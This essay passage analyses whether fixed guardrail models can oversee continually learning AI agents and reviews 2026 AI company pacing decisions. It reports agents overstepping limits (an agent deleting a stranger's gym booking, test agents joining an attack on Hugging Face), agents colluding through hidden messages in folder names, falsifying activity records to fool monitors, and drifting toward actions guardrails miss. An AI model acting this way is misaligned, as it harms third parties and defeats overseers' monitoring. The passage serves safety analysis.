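It's less clear who would pay for the guardrail. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian who asked an agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on a gym class waiting list. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a place, tested this by removing the first person on the list, and then could not put that person back. A good guardrail might have stopped it. The user objected as soon as he found out, but the person who lost the place was a stranger and not a customer of the agent's supplier. When strangers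 bear most of the harm, buyers will probably want less protection than everyone else would like, unless the law makes buyers or their suppliers pay for the harm.

This also changes what the third premise implies. An unused design protects nobody, so a guardrail has to be attached to the agents that could do serious damage, but it does not have to outsell agents. Wide use would not be enough, because a single dangerous agent without a guardrail could do the damage that guardrails prevented all the others from doing.

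### Reasons to sell a fixed version

Developers have some reasons of their own to keep a released model fixed, even when they could let it learn.

One obstacle to replacing frozen predictors with learning agents is reproducibility. A bank that wants to know why it received a bad forecast in March needs the model that made it. A large company could easily afford to archive every version. New weights every five hours make about 1,750 versions a year, which would take up roughly 245 terabytes at 140 gigabytes each, the size of Llama 3 70B. But the archive wouldn't help a customer that had tested its software against Monday's model and found on Friday that the model behaved differently.

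Privacy is a stronger reason. If a model trains on one client's documents, some of what it learned may turn up in its answers to another client, and the operator can't easily remove it from the weights. OpenAI's promise not to train on Team and Enterprise customers' content suggests that business customers care about this.

Fixed versions also make liability easier to settle. After an accident, the developer can produce test results for the exact system that failed. If the system has been learning from the customer's staff for six months, the developer and the customer can blame each other. Regulators that want to approve changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices, also push developers toward fixed versions.

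Finally, users could poison a model that learns from them. Someone who had bet on a bank's collapse could rate every forecast of its survival as useless. Experiments by Goel, Maji and Mazumder show that a little harmful data can be enough to make a small model unsafe.

These are good reasons for fixed *versions*, but they only partly support the kind of freezing the safety argument needs. A customer who wants reproducible results and a lawyer who wants a clear test record can both accept a model that stays fixed for three months and is then replaced by one trained on how users reacted to it. Among the reasons given, only privacy and data poisoning count against that training, and a developer can reduce both risks by asking users' permission and filtering the data. Developers could therefore all release models with fixed weights and still train each new model on the effects of the last.

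### A fixed guardrail and an agent that learns

The displacement argument is strongest against predictors when a guardrail with fixed weights has to monitor an agent that keeps learning. Even if customers want both, the guardrail may gradually become less effective as the agent changes.

As an invented example, suppose an agent proposes ten harmful actions a week, eight of a kind familiar to the guardrail and two of an unfamiliar kind. The guardrail stops 90 per cent of the familiar ones and 20 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, so 2.4 harmful actions a week get through. The agent's training rewards finished tasks, and blocked actions don't finish tasks, so the agent drifts towards actions the guardrail doesn't block. If all ten harmful actions end up being of the unfamiliar kind, eight a week get through. The agent has not become more inclined to do harm, and it need not be aware that it is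 evading a guardrail. Cursor's Composer drifted towards broken tool calls in much the same way, because its training never penalised them.

This differs from ordinary concept drift because the guardrail's own decisions help to cause it.

A guardrail that reasons about consequences should stay effective longer than a filter trained on examples of past misbehaviour. If it can infer that cancelling a stranger's booking harms the stranger, it doesn't need to have seen an agent do it. It can also use the agent's recent records as evidence without changing its weights. But an agent that learns from thousands of attempts is in effect searching for the guardrail's mistakes, and will find some that nobody thought to test. Bengio acknowledged in his talk that the agents would also need to be designed not to exploit the guardrail. He said he had plans for this but did not describe them.

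He would also have the guardrail block an action whenever its prediction of harm is uncertain. That is safer, but as an inventive agent learns, it proposes more actions that are unfamiliar to the guardrail, so more of them would be blocked. The guardrail would then block much of what made the learning agent worth buying, which would give the operator a commercial reason to loosen the guardrail as well as a safety reason to update it.

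Agents' behaviour can change faster than their weights do. Lu and Bengio describe how agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, which were supposed to work separately, found by May 2026 that they could leave notes for one another in a shared service for installing software. When OpenAI rebuilt the service and erased the notes, the agents began leaving messages in folder names. They shared discoveries and divided up tasks, and in July about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also worked out how to make an activity record show a different command from the one they had run, which would mislead a guardrail that relied on such records. About 7 per cent of the agents that investigators examined had tried falsifying records in this way on a small scale.

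### What the guardrail may learn from the agent

The obvious remedy is to train the guardrail on the agent's recent behavior. Whether this breaks consequence-invariance depends on how the operator uses the data.

Bengio rules out learning online from the predictor's real errors, so a guardrail that adjusts its weights every night based on how its decisions turned out would violate the requirement. If the operator instead collects a month of records, stops adding to the dataset, and trains a new guardrail to explain the data, the new guardrail can still meet the requirement.

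Those records still contain the old guardrail's effects, because what it blocked partly shaped the agent's behaviour. Bengio and colleagues allow such effects into a later training run as observations with their context attached. Without that context, the new guardrail's risk estimates can be dangerously wrong. Suppose 30 out of every 100 actions of some type would cause harm, and the guardrail blocks all of them. The log would contain 100 proposals and no harm. A new guardrail trained on this log, with no record of the blocking, would estimate the risk at zero and allow the next 100 actions. Thirty of those would cause harm, so the following version would estimate the risk at 30 per cent and block everything again. The guardrail could alternate like this indefinitely.

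Recording that the guardrail blocked an action removes the false lesson but doesn't show what the action would have done. The operator could find out by running some blocked actions in a sandbox, to the extent that the sandbox resembles the real world. The next table separates the data by use.

| Data | Use that keeps the guardrail consequence-invariant | Use that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's proposals, with the guardrail's estimates and decisions | Events for the next guardrail to explain | Rewarding estimates that made the agent behave differently |
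| What happened after permitted actions | Observations, marked as following a permitted action | Choosing between guardrails by their live errors or by the number of incidents |
| What happened when blocked actions ran in a sandbox | Evidence about the harm they cause | Rewarding a guardrail for steering the agent in the sandbox |
| Complaints about blocked actions | People may reconsider the threshold in the surrounding code | Training the guardrail to provoke fewer complaints |

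Most companies would probably choose the guardrail with the fewest recorded incidents. That count falls if a guardrail prevents harm, but also if the harms it lets through go unnoticed or unreported. Choosing by this count would favour a guardrail for its effects on the world, which consequence-invariance forbids.

Consequence-invariance also doesn't address the agent's incentives. If an agent's conduct trains its next guardrail, an agent able to plan that far ahead could use one type of action harmlessly for months so that the next guardrail would be more likely to allow it. When a questioner raised the general problem of poisoned data after Bengio's talk, Bengio pointed to his design's separation of facts from claims. For an agent, this means that any log it can alter should enter the dataset as its claim about what it did. Only measurements from equipment the agent can't reach should count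 as facts.

Lu and Bengio suggest getting such measurements from a silent monitor, which receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel and cannot question the agent, change its inputs or write anywhere the agent can read. If nobody acts on the monitor's estimates before the outcomes are known, the estimates resemble the withheld answers of a counterfactual oracle, and training on their errors would not reward influence. Bengio and colleagues' stricter rule against using errors from deployment would still forbid this training. But the monitor's purpose is to warn people, and if someone stops the agent because of a warning, the monitor has affected the outcome. Lu and Bengio also want records of decisions and outcomes to support "continuing improvement". They could use those records freely to improve permissions and other ordinary software, but could train the predictor on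 them only within the limits in the table.

With the data separated like this, the operator can keep the safety argument while updating the guardrail, but can't update it very quickly. If the agent gets new weights every five hours and the guardrail is three months old, the agent has been through more than 400 versions since the guardrail's last update. The operator could test each new agent against the current guardrail before releasing it, but this would limit how fast the agent could learn, and a competitor without a guardrail wouldn't have that limit.

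### What companies gave up in 2026

Whether companies would accept a limit like that depends partly on how they behave when safety and speed conflict, and some evidence of this emerged in 2026. In September, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, and he called on AI companies to slow down. On 30 November he set out what Anthropic would do.

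Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also improve safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission.

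Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, to improve its safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said no incident prompted this, and that the delay had let staff find and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems. The company had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

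WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as arguing that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, a six-week delay is a real disadvantage, since it would take up nearly half of a three-month lead. Investors did not obviously mind, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, but a provider of stock indexes was adding the company at the same time, which forced some funds to buy.

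The 14-day wait is much less impressive. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls it hopelessly inadequate. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a published model of AI progress to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by only 37 days, because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

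Outsiders also can't check the dates. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company will decide for itself when it is ready to resume. Anthropic kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos in November. The post still accepts that Anthropic postponed something, since the company had already disclosed a delay of over a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

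OpenAI's record that year is harder to interpret. According to Lu and Bengio, one of its teams noticed unauthorised communication between agents in late May, but the tests continued until security monitoring led to a wider investigation on 19 July. The team had not understood how serious the problem was, so continuing the tests looks more like a failure of monitoring than a decision to put speed first.

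Anthropic's delays are evidence against the strictest version of the second premise, that a company always takes the faster or more capable option. They are largely consistent with Gwern's version, in which people systematically prefer agents but fear of disasters may still slow adoption. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and that he argues self-regulation is not enough because one company that ignores the rules could endanger the public.

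The delays are also only indirect evidence about frozen predictors. Anthropic postponed building and using more capable models, but it wasn't choosing between a model that learns from its users and one that doesn't, and it didn't ask customers to accept a less useful design permanently. A company that chose not to train on its users' reactions, and kept its customers while rivals trained on theirs, would be much better evidence against the premise. Cursor has made the opposite choice, and its Composer model learns from users several times a day.
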